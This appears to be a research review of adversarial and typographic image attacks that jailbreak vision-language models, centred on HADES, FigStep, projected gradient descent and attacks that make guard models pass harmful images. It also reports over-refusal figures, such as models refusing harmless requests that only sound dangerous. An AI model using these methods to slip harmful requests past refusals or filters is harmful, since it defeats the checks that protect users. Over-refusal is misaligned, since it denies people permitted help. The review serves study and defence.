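# Adversarial images that conceal harmful content from multimodal AI models: attacks, causes and defences

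## How a model reads an image and how a small change misleads it

An adversarial image is one whose pixels someone has changed to make an AI model mistake what it shows. The mistake matters most in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but an altered image can stop them from refusing. Many developers also run separate safety filters on user inputs and model answers, and an altered image can cause a filter to pass material it should block.

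This problem predates multimodal chatbots. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong label, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation and a way to compute such a picture in a single step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put attack and defence into one mathematical framework, in which the attacker looks for the change within a fixed limit that most increases the model's error, and the developer trains the model to keep its error small even under that change.

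### From pixels to words

To a computer, a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A language model instead processes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most vision-language models connect images to text using three parts that run in sequence. The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. The connector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents text. The language model then processes the image vectors and the word vectors as one sequence and produces its answer token by token.

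LLaVA, an early open model, has this design in its simplest form. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined an existing vision encoder to an existing language model with a single matrix, W. The language model receives H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is a row of vectors, each the same length as its word vectors. The researchers first trained only W, on about 595,000 pictures with captions, so that the language model would produce each picture's caption. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about pictures.

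Newer models build these parts differently. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Gemma 3, whose encoder divides an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and then averages neighbouring patch vectors until 256 remain. In Qwen3-VL, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each block of four patch vectors into one. Additional connectors carry vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Qwen3-VL's first training stage again adjusts only the connector, and three later stages train all the parts together.

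Some developers no longer start from a finished encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared the options at equal total compute. An encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as one that had been trained separately first, while models with no encoder did worse on questions about images. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) names Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among recent models that learn from images during their base training. This change matters when reading the safety literature, much of which tested LLaVA and its contemporaries, in which vision was added late to a text model. It has less effect on whether attacks are possible, because in all these designs an unbroken chain of differentiable operations connects every pixel to the probability of every output word.

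Two kinds of protection act along this path. Refusal training changes the weights of the language model itself so that it is likely to refuse harmful requests. Guard models are separate classifiers that label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) calls these model-level and system-level protection. The guard model it describes, from Meta, can check the user's text and image before the main model answers, or check the answer afterwards. Checking the input is harder, because the meaning of a request may depend on what it refers to. The paper gives the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a photograph of several objects, only some of which may be illegal to sell. Later guard models such as *SingGuard* (2026) assess the image, the question and the answer together. With both kinds of protection in place, an attacker may have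 to get past an input check, the model's own refusal and an output check.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Researchers use "alignment" in two senses. Cross-modal alignment is the match between a model's representations of an image and of text with the same meaning. Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A model can have either without the other. For example, a model that describes photographs accurately but never refuses a request has good cross-modal alignment and no safety alignment, while a text-only chatbot that refuses harmful requests has only safety alignment.

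The language model in a vision-language model learned to refuse mostly from text, so its refusals depend on internal states that harmful words produce. Those refusals would carry over to images if a picture of a weapon produced the same states as the word for it. But the usual training of the connector rewards the model for producing the right caption, which it can do even when its internal states for the picture are far from its states for the words.

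Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for this mismatch in three open models. They paired harmful pictures with captions of the same content and asked each model to describe the harmful material. The models refused between about 7% and 89% of the time on text, depending on the model and the topic, but never more than 5.72% of the time on images. The absolute rates need some caution because the topics included alcohol and cigarettes, and the test counted a refusal to describe them as a success. That does not easily explain the gap between text and images, because the content was the same in both.

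Xu and colleagues then located the layers of the language model at which words of apology start to become more likely. At those layers, the states for an image and its matching text were less similar than expected from an independent measure of their shared meaning. When the researchers added the average state of the text to the states of the image, the models refused more often, and the increase was largest at the layers they had identified. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause. But adding the text's state also gives the model information in the form it handles best, so the experiment cannot fully distinguish the effect of a better match between image and text from the effect of a textual hint.

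*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) compared a handful of open models and found that those with a greater distance between image and text representations tended to answer a larger share of harmful prompts harmfully. The correlation was 0.71 for the finished models. The distance measured right after the connector's training predicted the later rate of harmful answers slightly better, at 0.78, but both figures are fragile because they rest on so few models. Yang and colleagues also retrained models with a penalty on the distance, which reduced the rate of harmful answers by up to 16.3% on LLaVA-1.5, although they had added no safety examples.

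The mismatch described so far is an accident of training, but an attacker can also produce one on purpose. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, divide such attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack pushes the representation of an image away from any text that fits it, so that the model misunderstands the image. A targeted attack pulls the representation toward content the attacker has chosen, which may be harmful. Targeted attacks depend on fairly good cross-modal alignment, because the image has to convey enough meaning for the language model to act on it, but in a form that does not trigger a refusal.

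Current models receive safety training on images and refuse many harmful requests that come with one, but this refusal does not automatically carry over from one type of task to another. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 78.0% and 88.8% of harmful questions about images in two test sets. When harmful requests asked it to locate something in the image instead, it refused only 9.7% and 15.0%. Further training on examples from the same two domains raised both of these lower rates above 92%, so a model can learn to refuse such requests too.

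### How many small changes add up

A simplified model helps explain why a change that nobody can see can affect a decision. Suppose the decision depends on a single score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs: s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The inputs are the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Each value can shift by at most 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

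One such shift moves the score by about 0.00003. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, and then all the shifts push in the same direction:

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

If the signs of the shifts are random, most of them cancel. The typical size of the total then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

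√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

The two images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, yet one changes the score almost 400 times as much as the other. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds that a model refuses. A drop of 4.7 would cut a 90% chance of refusal to about 7%. The random change would alter that 90% chance by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a general rule for the worst-case change in the score. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a largest permitted shift of ε per input, it is ε × m × n, so it grows with the number of inputs even when the limit on each pixel stays the same. Random noise with a mean of zero, by contrast, has an expected effect of zero. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier covered handwritten digits in random noise until a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half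 of them right. It got none right after far smaller adversarial changes.

Real networks are not weighted sums, so the linear account does not fully describe them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's central assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version. The assumption failed, as the network's behaviour was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The weighted-sum example therefore explains how thousands of tiny shifts can add up, but not everything about where a given network is weak.

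### Finding the change

In a real network, the attacker uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to find the useful direction, because it cannot be read directly from the weights. The attacker first defines a loss L, a number that is low when the model produces the result the attacker wants. The gradient, written ∇ₓL, gives how fast L would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Ordinary training uses the same calculation, except that the attacker adjusts the picture instead of the weights.

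The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most the attacker may change any pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every value by the full ε at once, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so a single large step often misses better perturbations.

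Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adapted to an attacker who wants to lower L, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Mądry and colleagues ran the method on small image classifiers from as many as 100,000 random starting points per picture. The runs ended at different altered pictures that were almost equally damaging. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which their experiments supported but did not prove.

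This method suits images far better than text. A pixel value can change by a tiny amount, whereas an attack on text has to try replacing whole words. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares how many different inputs each allows. In MiniGPT-4, an open model, an image takes up as much of the input as 32 text tokens. Those tokens allow at most about 10¹²⁸ combinations of words, while the pixels allow about 10 to the power of 362,507 different images. When Qi and colleagues ran the same attack through text, it took roughly twelve times as much computation.

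### Access, transfer and success

Projected gradient descent needs white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, including an open-weight guard model, has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Li and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

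An attacker without full access to a model can still make an adversarial input on another model and try it on the target. This works if the input transfers, meaning that it also misleads a model it was not made on. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer in their first experiments, but it was erratic. They made adversarial digits on each of six small classifiers and tried them on the other five, which produced error rates from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair. A high success rate with full access is therefore a poor guide to how the same image will affect a model that the attacker cannot inspect.

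Researchers usually measure such results by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden result. The judge may be a person but is often another model. Yang and colleagues, for example, used a classifier to label each answer as harmful or not, then divided the number of harmful answers by the number of prompts. The rate depends on the judge and the choice of requests, so figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable. It also covers only attacks that aim at forbidden output. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, instead studied attacks that aim to cause wrong answers to harmless questions about pictures, and measured the loss of accuracy. LLaVA-1.5 started out more accurate than Llama 3.2 Vision but lost more accuracy under attack, so a higher score on ordinary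 tests does not necessarily mean greater robustness.

### Three kinds of concealment

Descriptions of these attacks often refer to images that "hide" harmful content. The phrase covers three situations, which differ in who or what fails to detect the content.

An attacker can move a harmful request out of the text and into the image. The simplest way is to use a typographic image, which shows words that the model reads as text. FigStep, an attack that Li and colleagues describe, works this way. Anyone who looks at the image can read the request, but the attack evades protections that work on typed text, including refusal training with few examples of requests in this form. It needs no gradients and no access to the model's weights.

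A perturbation can also be invisible to people. If the budget ε is small, the altered photograph looks like the original. This helps an attacker only if a person will look at the image. An attacker who attaches the image to their own chatbot request has no one to deceive, so Qi and colleagues tested images with no budget, which started from random noise and could take any pixel values. Invisibility matters more when the attacker plants the image where someone else will pass it to a model.

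Finally, an attacker can alter a harmful image so that a guard model used as a filter labels it safe, while a person can still see the harmful content. Chi and colleagues demonstrated this on their own guard model, with changes small enough to preserve the picture's content.

An attack need not do all three. A typographic image hides nothing from a human viewer, and an image of pure noise can make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, even though the image looks suspicious. An invisible change may only make a model miscount the dogs in a photograph. Some attacks combine methods. HADES, for example, moves harmful words into an image and then adds changes computed from gradients.

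## Comparisons of the same request with and without an image

Any image might weaken a model's refusals, so researchers need to measure that effect before they attribute a result to an attack's specially prepared image. They can do this by sending a model the same harmful request twice, once as text alone and once with an ordinary picture, and comparing the answers.

### Blank and harmful images

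*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HADES, opens with such a comparison. The researchers had GPT-4 list 50 harmful keywords in each of five categories: violence, financial crime, violation of privacy, self-harm and animal abuse. Each keyword had three requests, for a total of 750, and a matching photograph from the web.

The researchers gave every request to the backbone, the language model before any training on images. They then gave it to the finished vision-language model with no image, with a blank image and with the harmful photograph. A separate model classified each answer as harmful or not. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the five categories.

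| Model | Training of the language model on images | Backbone | Text only | Blank image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | full | 28.93 | 26.13 | 54.13 | 68.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | partial | 28.93 | 26.67 | 51.73 | 62.80 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | partial | 0.13 | 8.67 | 34.00 | 43.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | none | 0.13 | 2.80 | 8.80 | 23.47 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | not public | 7.50 | 0.00 | 23.33 | 30.67 |
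| GPT-4V | not public | 1.07 | 4.80 | 3.87 | 7.20 |

For the fully trained LLaVA-1.5, adding a blank image raised the rate of harmful answers by 28 percentage points, or 210 answers out of 750. Harmful photographs added another 105. The blank image therefore accounted for two thirds of the total increase. The rate rose in every category, including self-harm, where it was 10.00% with text only, 30.67% with a blank image and 46.67% with a harmful one.

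The blank-image effect was not universal even in 2024. GPT-4V gave 36 harmful answers with text only and 29 with a blank image, a difference too small to mean much. It gave 54 with harmful photographs. For Gemini Pro Vision, the rise of 23 points may overstate the effect of the image. The model gave no harmful answers in any of the five categories with text only, which is odd because its backbone gave them 7.50% of the time.

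The same requests are used in every condition, so their topic and wording cannot explain the difference in results. The design therefore measures the average effect of adding an image. It cannot identify the internal cause, because an image also makes the input longer and adds vectors unlike those of ordinary words. It also cannot establish why a harmful photograph is worse than a blank image, because the photographs were both harmful and relevant to the request. The researchers did not test harmless pictures of a related subject or harmful pictures of an unrelated one.

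*Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) extended the comparison to internet memes. Models refused less often when a harmful request came with a meme than when it was text only, and they completed more of the harmful tasks. Memes also reduced refusals more than the synthetic and typographic images common in safety tests. Earlier turns of conversation gave partial protection, but the models remained less safe than without an image.

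### What training on images does to refusals

Li, Guo and colleagues also concluded from their table that a language model loses more of its safety alignment when developers adjust more of its weights while teaching it to use images. Two pairs of models are relevant to this claim, and one pair is much better evidence than the other.

The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 share a backbone and a vision encoder. The developers trained all the language model's weights in one version and used LoRA in the other, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. With harmful photographs, the fully trained version gave harmful answers 68.13% of the time and the LoRA version 62.80%. The gap shrinks to 2.4 points with a blank image and disappears with text only. These results suggest that fuller training modestly increases harmful answers, but only when an image is present.

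The gap between MiniGPT-4 (23.47%) and MiniGPT-v2 (43.87%) is larger, but it is weaker evidence. Both use Llama-2-Chat as their backbone, and only MiniGPT-v2's developers trained the language model on images. But the two systems also differ in their connectors and training data, so the 20-point gap cannot be attributed to the amount of training alone.

MiniGPT-4's language model has the same weights as the backbone, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.80% to 23.47% when a harmful photograph came with the request. An image can therefore weaken refusals even in a language model that has had no training on images. With text only, MiniGPT-4's rate was 2.80%, compared with 0.13% for the backbone. Since the weights were identical, something else in the set-up must have caused that difference, perhaps the standard text that surrounds each request, so gaps of two or three points in this table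 are weak evidence.

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training more directly. They trained Llama-2-Chat on LLaVA's image data and measured its safety every 400 steps. To rule out unsafe training data as the cause of any decline, they first removed unsafe text and images with automatic filters. The average rate of harmful answers to text-only requests still rose during training, from 10.4% to 54.4%. Much of that average comes from a test set of requests worded to evade refusals, on which the rate reached 58.1%. On the other test set, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) had reported a similar decline in safety a few months earlier.

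Llama-2-Chat's scores on general language tasks hardly changed, so the training did not simply make it a worse language model. The training did make it less cautious overall, and some of the caution it lost was excessive. The original refused 68.0% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, while the trained version refused 19.6%.

These results seem to conflict with those for LLaVA-1.5, which was no less safe than its backbone on text alone. The difference is probably due to how safe the two backbones were before training on images. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, which already gave harmful answers to 28.93% of the requests, so there was less safety to lose. Llama-2-Chat had gone through extensive safety training, and MiniGPT-v2, which is also built on it, did become less safe on text. Training on images can thus make a model refuse fewer harmful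 text requests, and attaching an image to a request can reduce refusals further.

### A blank image can also make a model stricter

The early studies counted only answers to harmful requests. A model that refuses more of them may have become better at recognising harm, or it may be refusing more of everything. To tell which, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, also sent harmless requests that sound risky. They tested 17 open models on 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests, none of which mentioned an image. Five models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, which gave 22 settings in total.

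Their measure comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that treats a yes-or-no decision as a comparison with a threshold. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, the threshold is

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower c means the model refuses more. With text only, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, which gives c = −½ × (1.29 − 0.25) = −0.52. With a blank image, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, which gives c = −½ × (1.85 + 0.65) = −1.25. The blank image therefore moved the threshold by 0.73 towards refusal. The refusal rate rose by 34.1 percentage points for harmless requests, compared with 6.7 for harmful ones.

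The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5, both released with a safety dataset called VLGuard, moved in opposite directions. One refused 61.8% of harmful requests with text only and 29.3% with a blank image, while the other's refusal rate rose from 87.2% to 95.4%. The two have the same design, so the direction must depend on how their developers trained them, but Zhang and colleagues could not explain what determines it.

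The researchers also tested whether the image's content matters. One everyday photograph, attached to every request, had nearly the same effect as the blank image, with a correlation of 0.97 across the settings. Neutral filler text as long as the image input did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where they could make this comparison, so the extra input length does not explain the shift in most models. The drops in refusals are an upper limit on the harm, because the researchers did not check whether the answers that weren't refusals contained anything dangerous.

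A month earlier, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had concluded instead, in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, that refusal depends primarily on the text and not on the image, which Zhang and colleagues call incorrect. Li's team tested 472 harmful requests on ten open models, with no image, a blank image, harmless and harmful photographs, and other kinds of image. Five models refused more than 90% of the requests in every condition. When the team attached harmful pictures to harmless questions, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time.

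The two sets of measurements conflict less than the conclusions do. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose requests that models consistently refuse as text, and a shift in the threshold barely changes a refusal rate that is already near 100%. A shift of 0.5 towards refusal raises a rate of 50% to 69%, but a rate of 97% only to 99%. Both teams tested Qwen3-VL-8B and found that its refusal rate on harmful requests rose by about 1.5 points with a blank image, from roughly 97% to 98.5%. Only Zhang and colleagues sent harmless requests, and the model's refusal rate on those rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. The text determines the outcome in most clear-cut cases, but an image can change it in many borderline ones.

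There were exceptions even among clear-cut requests. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a harmful photograph lowered the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 90.7% to 76.9%. It raised the refusal rate of the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B from 85.6% to 95.6%, and a blank image raised it by the same amount.

### Moving the meaning into the picture

In the comparisons so far, the text contained the whole request and the image was an addition. Other studies put part or all of the request in the image and compare the model's response with its response to a text-only version that means the same. This tests whether the model applies the same standards to images as to text.

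*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 prompts whose danger is clear only from the picture and the words together, such as the question "Should I drink all of this?" with a photograph of bleach. It also includes text-only versions that name the object. Human annotators labelled the answers from two models. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with pictures and 2.5% of the text-only versions. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of each.

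The annotators also counted answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request, for example by misreading the picture. These made up 9.0% of MiniCPM-2.6's answers to requests with pictures and 2.3% of its answers to text-only requests. For GPT-4o, the figures were 5.5% and 0.5%. Comparing only unsafe answers can therefore understate the gap, because a model that misreads a picture may seem to have handled the request safely.

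Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, tested 16 models on the same requests with and without pictures and often found worse results with pictures. They made the text versions by having a language model merge each picture and question into one sentence. That sentence may state a danger that the tested model would otherwise have to recognise in the picture, so some of the difference probably reflects weaker visual understanding rather than a separate standard for images.

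When a plainly harmful request is given entirely as an image, newer models often refuse it as reliably as they do in text. *MUSE* (2026) tested six models on 200 harmful goals, each in a single message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% of them as text and 96% as images, and Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% as text and 96% as images. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 96% for text to 71% for images, but none of its valid answers fully complied. The test did not count unresponsive answers as refusals, which explains at least part of the drop.

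Smaller open models still show a wide gap between text and image requests, even when given written safety guidance. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three reasoning models with such guidance on 100 harmful requests from FigStep, the typographic attack. LLaVA-CoT followed none of the requests as text but 51.5% of them as images. The rate rose from 2.0% for text to 21.0% for images with MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and from 25.3% to 39.2% with R1-OneVision.

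A gap can also reappear in larger models when the request is disguised. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) compared requests in a visual cipher with equivalents in a text cipher on six frontier models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual version succeeded for 40.9% of requests and the text version for 10.7%, counting a request as successful if any of five attempts worked. With a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%, a gap of 11 points instead of 30.

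Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the exception among the six models. On the other five, the two versions differed by about eight points at most, and the text version did slightly better on two. With another kind of disguise, text succeeded more often than images on every model the researchers tested with both. They point out that models often misunderstood the pictures, so some visual attacks may have failed because the models couldn't interpret them, and these attacks could start to work as models improve. The experiment shows that a frontier model's safety can differ between text and images, but it doesn't show that images are always less safe.

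Developers of recent safety training methods report large gains on prompts whose image and text are harmless separately but harmful together. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) compared one elaborate method, Pragma-VL, with ordinary training on examples made for this kind of danger. Without further safety training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 26.3% of these prompts safely and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 13.2%. Pragma-VL, which uses about 123,000 annotated examples, raised the rates to as much as 61.1% and 68.9%. Ordinary training on 1,400 examples raised them to 69.5% and 73.7%. It also caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests than Pragma-VL did (7.0% compared with 42.3% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B).

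The less resource-intensive method had the advantage of examples aimed at exactly what the test measures, so the result does not show that it is better in general. Lee, Shu and Xiong use the result to argue that scoring a model's answers cannot measure how firmly the safe behaviour is established. With full access to the trained models, they lowered the safety scores by up to 65 points while the answers stayed coherent.

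## The HADES experiment: what hiding, amplifying and gradient updates each add

After comparing ordinary images, Li and colleagues built HADES (hiding and amplifying harmfulness in images to destroy multimodal alignment). The attack has three stages, and the researchers measured its success after each one, which gives an estimate of what each stage contributes.

The experiment used the same 750 requests as before, each containing one harmful word or phrase. In the starting condition, the model received the whole request as text, together with a typographic image of the harmful word. The hiding stage removes the word from the text and refers the model to the image instead. This is meant to get the request past refusal training that covered mostly text. The picture stage adds a generated picture of a related harmful scene, which makes the image more harmful and helps the model interpret the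 request. The gradient stage adds another image, computed from the model's gradients to make the model more likely to comply.

The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the five categories.

| Model | Word in text and image | Word in image only | Harmful picture added | Gradient image added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (full training) | 65.60 | 58.13 | 78.53 | 90.26 |
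| LLaVA-1.5 (LoRA) | 62.13 | 48.00 | 78.93 | 88.93 |
| LLaVA on Llama-2-Chat | 31.07 | 37.60 | 64.93 | 82.53 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 34.40 | 51.33 | 71.60 | not run |
| GPT-4V | 1.73 | 3.20 | 15.07 | not run |

### What the headline figures combine

The abstract by Li and colleagues reports success rates of 90.26% for LLaVA-1.5 and 71.60% for Gemini Pro Vision, but the two figures come from different versions of the attack. The LLaVA-1.5 figure includes the gradient stage, which needs full access to the model. The researchers did not have that access to Gemini or GPT-4V, so the Gemini figure comes from the attack without gradients. Without the gradient stage, the rate for LLaVA-1.5 is 78.53%, which reduces the gap between the two models from about nineteen percentage points to seven.

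The picture stage made the largest difference on every model, adding 20 points on LLaVA-1.5, 27 on LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat, 20 on Gemini and 12 on GPT-4V. GPT-4V's results varied sharply by topic. Of its 113 harmful answers after this stage, 107 were about violence, financial crime or privacy, and only six were about self-harm or animal abuse.

The gradient stage added about 12 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and 18 on LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat. These gains look modest partly because most requests were already succeeding before this final stage. The stage cut the remaining failures roughly in half on all three open models. On LLaVA-1.5, failures fell from 161 of the 750 requests to 73. The stage helped most on topics where success rates had been lower. For LLaVA-1.5, success on self-harm requests rose from 62.00% to 89.33%, while success on violence requests, already at 94.00%, rose by less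 than a point.

The experiment had no control for the gradient stage, such as a blank image or random noise of the same size in the same place. Some of the gain could therefore come from adding an extra image, whatever its content. This seems unlikely to explain a large share of the gain, given how much the rates rose on self-harm, but the experiment does not rule it out.

Li and colleagues also tested whether images prepared for one of the three LLaVA models worked on the other two, using violence requests, and found similar success rates. But attacks with these requests had already succeeded 94% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 without a gradient image, so the test provides little evidence about whether the gradient image itself transfers. They reported no such test on Gemini or GPT-4V.

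### Why hiding the word sometimes backfired

Taking the harmful word out of the text lowered attack success on LLaVA-1.5 by 7 points in the fully trained version and 14 in the LoRA version, but raised it by 7 points on LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat and 17 on Gemini. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to two weaknesses in LLaVA-1.5. It read text in images poorly, so it sometimes mistook a harmful request for a harmless one and answered harmlessly. Its language model, Vicuna, also had weak safety training, so the hiding stage had fewer refusals to get around.

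The two reasons work together. Suppose misreading the word prevents a fifth of the harmful answers a model would otherwise give. LLaVA-1.5, starting at 65.60%, would lose about 13 points, while LLaVA with Llama-2-Chat, starting at 31.07%, would lose about 6. The Llama-2-Chat version, which has stronger safety training, also has more refusals that the attack can turn into answers. This explanation fits the averages, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often each model misread the word. The results also vary by topic, as the attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell by 20 points for financial crime and rose by 4 for self-harm.

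Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, tested the effect of hiding on three open models. They used the same images throughout, with both the typographic word and the harmful picture present, and changed only the text. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Model | Harmful word in the text | Harmless text |
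|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.9 | 67.0 |
| ShareGPT4V | 71.7 | 66.8 |
| InternVL-Chat | 31.7 | 67.7 |

Hiding again lowered the attack success rate on the least safe model and raised it on the safest. The three models' rates differed by more than 50 points when the text was openly harmful, but by less than a point when it was harmless. Hiding may have removed most of the protection that refusal training gave InternVL-Chat, and all three models may then have failed to understand a similar share of the requests.

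Li and colleagues expected HADES to become more effective as models got better at reading text in images, but newer evidence does not support this as a general rule. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models the same harmful instructions as text and as typographic images. The instructions succeeded 50.70% of the time as text and 40.59% as images. Excluding inputs that a model had misunderstood changed these figures to 50.89% and 42.34%, so misreading accounts for less than a fifth of the gap. Unlike in HADES, the image held the whole instruction instead of a single word, and the instructions used framings, such as fiction or academic analysis, that can weaken refusals by themselves. Still, the results show that moving a request into an image does not always help the attacker, even when the model can read it.

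Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, object that HADES cannot separate the effects of text and image because it changes both. This is a fair criticism of any comparison between the finished attack and the original request, but it applies less to the results by stage. The hiding stage changed only the text, and the picture and gradient stages changed only the image.

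### Harmful, or merely relevant?

The picture stage raised success on every model, but the reason is less certain. Li and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the harmfulness of the pictures. They produced each picture in several rounds, aiming to make it more harmful each time, and success rose until it began to level off at the fifth round. They also observe that the picture gives context, which helped LLaVA-1.5 recover from its misreadings. A picture can have both effects, and the experiment didn't test related but harmless pictures, which would have helped separate them.

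Wei and colleagues covered the HADES pictures with increasing amounts of noise and found that attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded less often as the harmful content became harder to see. But noise also removes the picture's connection to the request, so either change could explain the result. In another test, they ranked the five pictures available for each request by how closely each matched the text. Closer matches succeeded more often, which suggests that relevance matters, although the five pictures may also have differed in how harmful they were.

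Chen and colleagues tested the effect of relevance more directly. They kept the same harmful instructions and generated scenes, but paired each instruction with a scene made for a different one. Attack success on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by about 12 percentage points. Results on the other models showed no detectable effect or were hard to interpret. The study did not use HADES, and the mismatched scenes may also have lowered success by distracting the model.

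The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a relevant picture can weaken refusals by making a request look legitimate, as well as by making it look more harmful. In their tests, requests succeeded 34.77% of the time with no picture. A danger-related picture raised this by 8.45 points, one suggesting a professional role by 8.83, and pictures of authorisation documents by 12.96. An irrelevant nature photograph added less than one point. The gains were smaller than those from the picture stage of HADES, but these requests made sense without a picture.

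### Hidden from text-side training, not from people

The "hiding" in HADES's name means keeping the harmful word out of the typed text. Like FigStep, HADES moves harmful content into an image, where anyone can read it. The image also shows a harmful scene beside the word. A filter that checks only typed text would miss the word, though the rest of the sentence may still give a clue to what the user wants.

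The gradient image does not try to be invisible either. HADES sets no perturbation budget, and its only limit is that the result must be a valid image:

x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ʷˣʰˣᶜ

Here x is a blank starting image, δ is the change, and w, h and c are the image's width, height and number of colour channels. Each value in the changed image can be anything from 0 to 1. If the blank image is pure black or white, a value can change by as much as 1, about 32 times what a budget of 8/255 allows. The success rates for HADES are therefore not evidence about attacks limited to imperceptible changes.

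The models often recognised the harmful content and answered anyway, so recognition is evidently not enough to make a model refuse. Li and colleagues sorted the successful attacks on Gemini and GPT-4V and found that some answers began by naming the word in the typographic image and others by describing the harmful scene, though the largest group followed the instruction directly. Wei and colleagues, who used the HADES requests with openly harmful text, found that many harmful answers also warned that the activity was illegal or unethical.

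### Retries, the judge and earlier attacks

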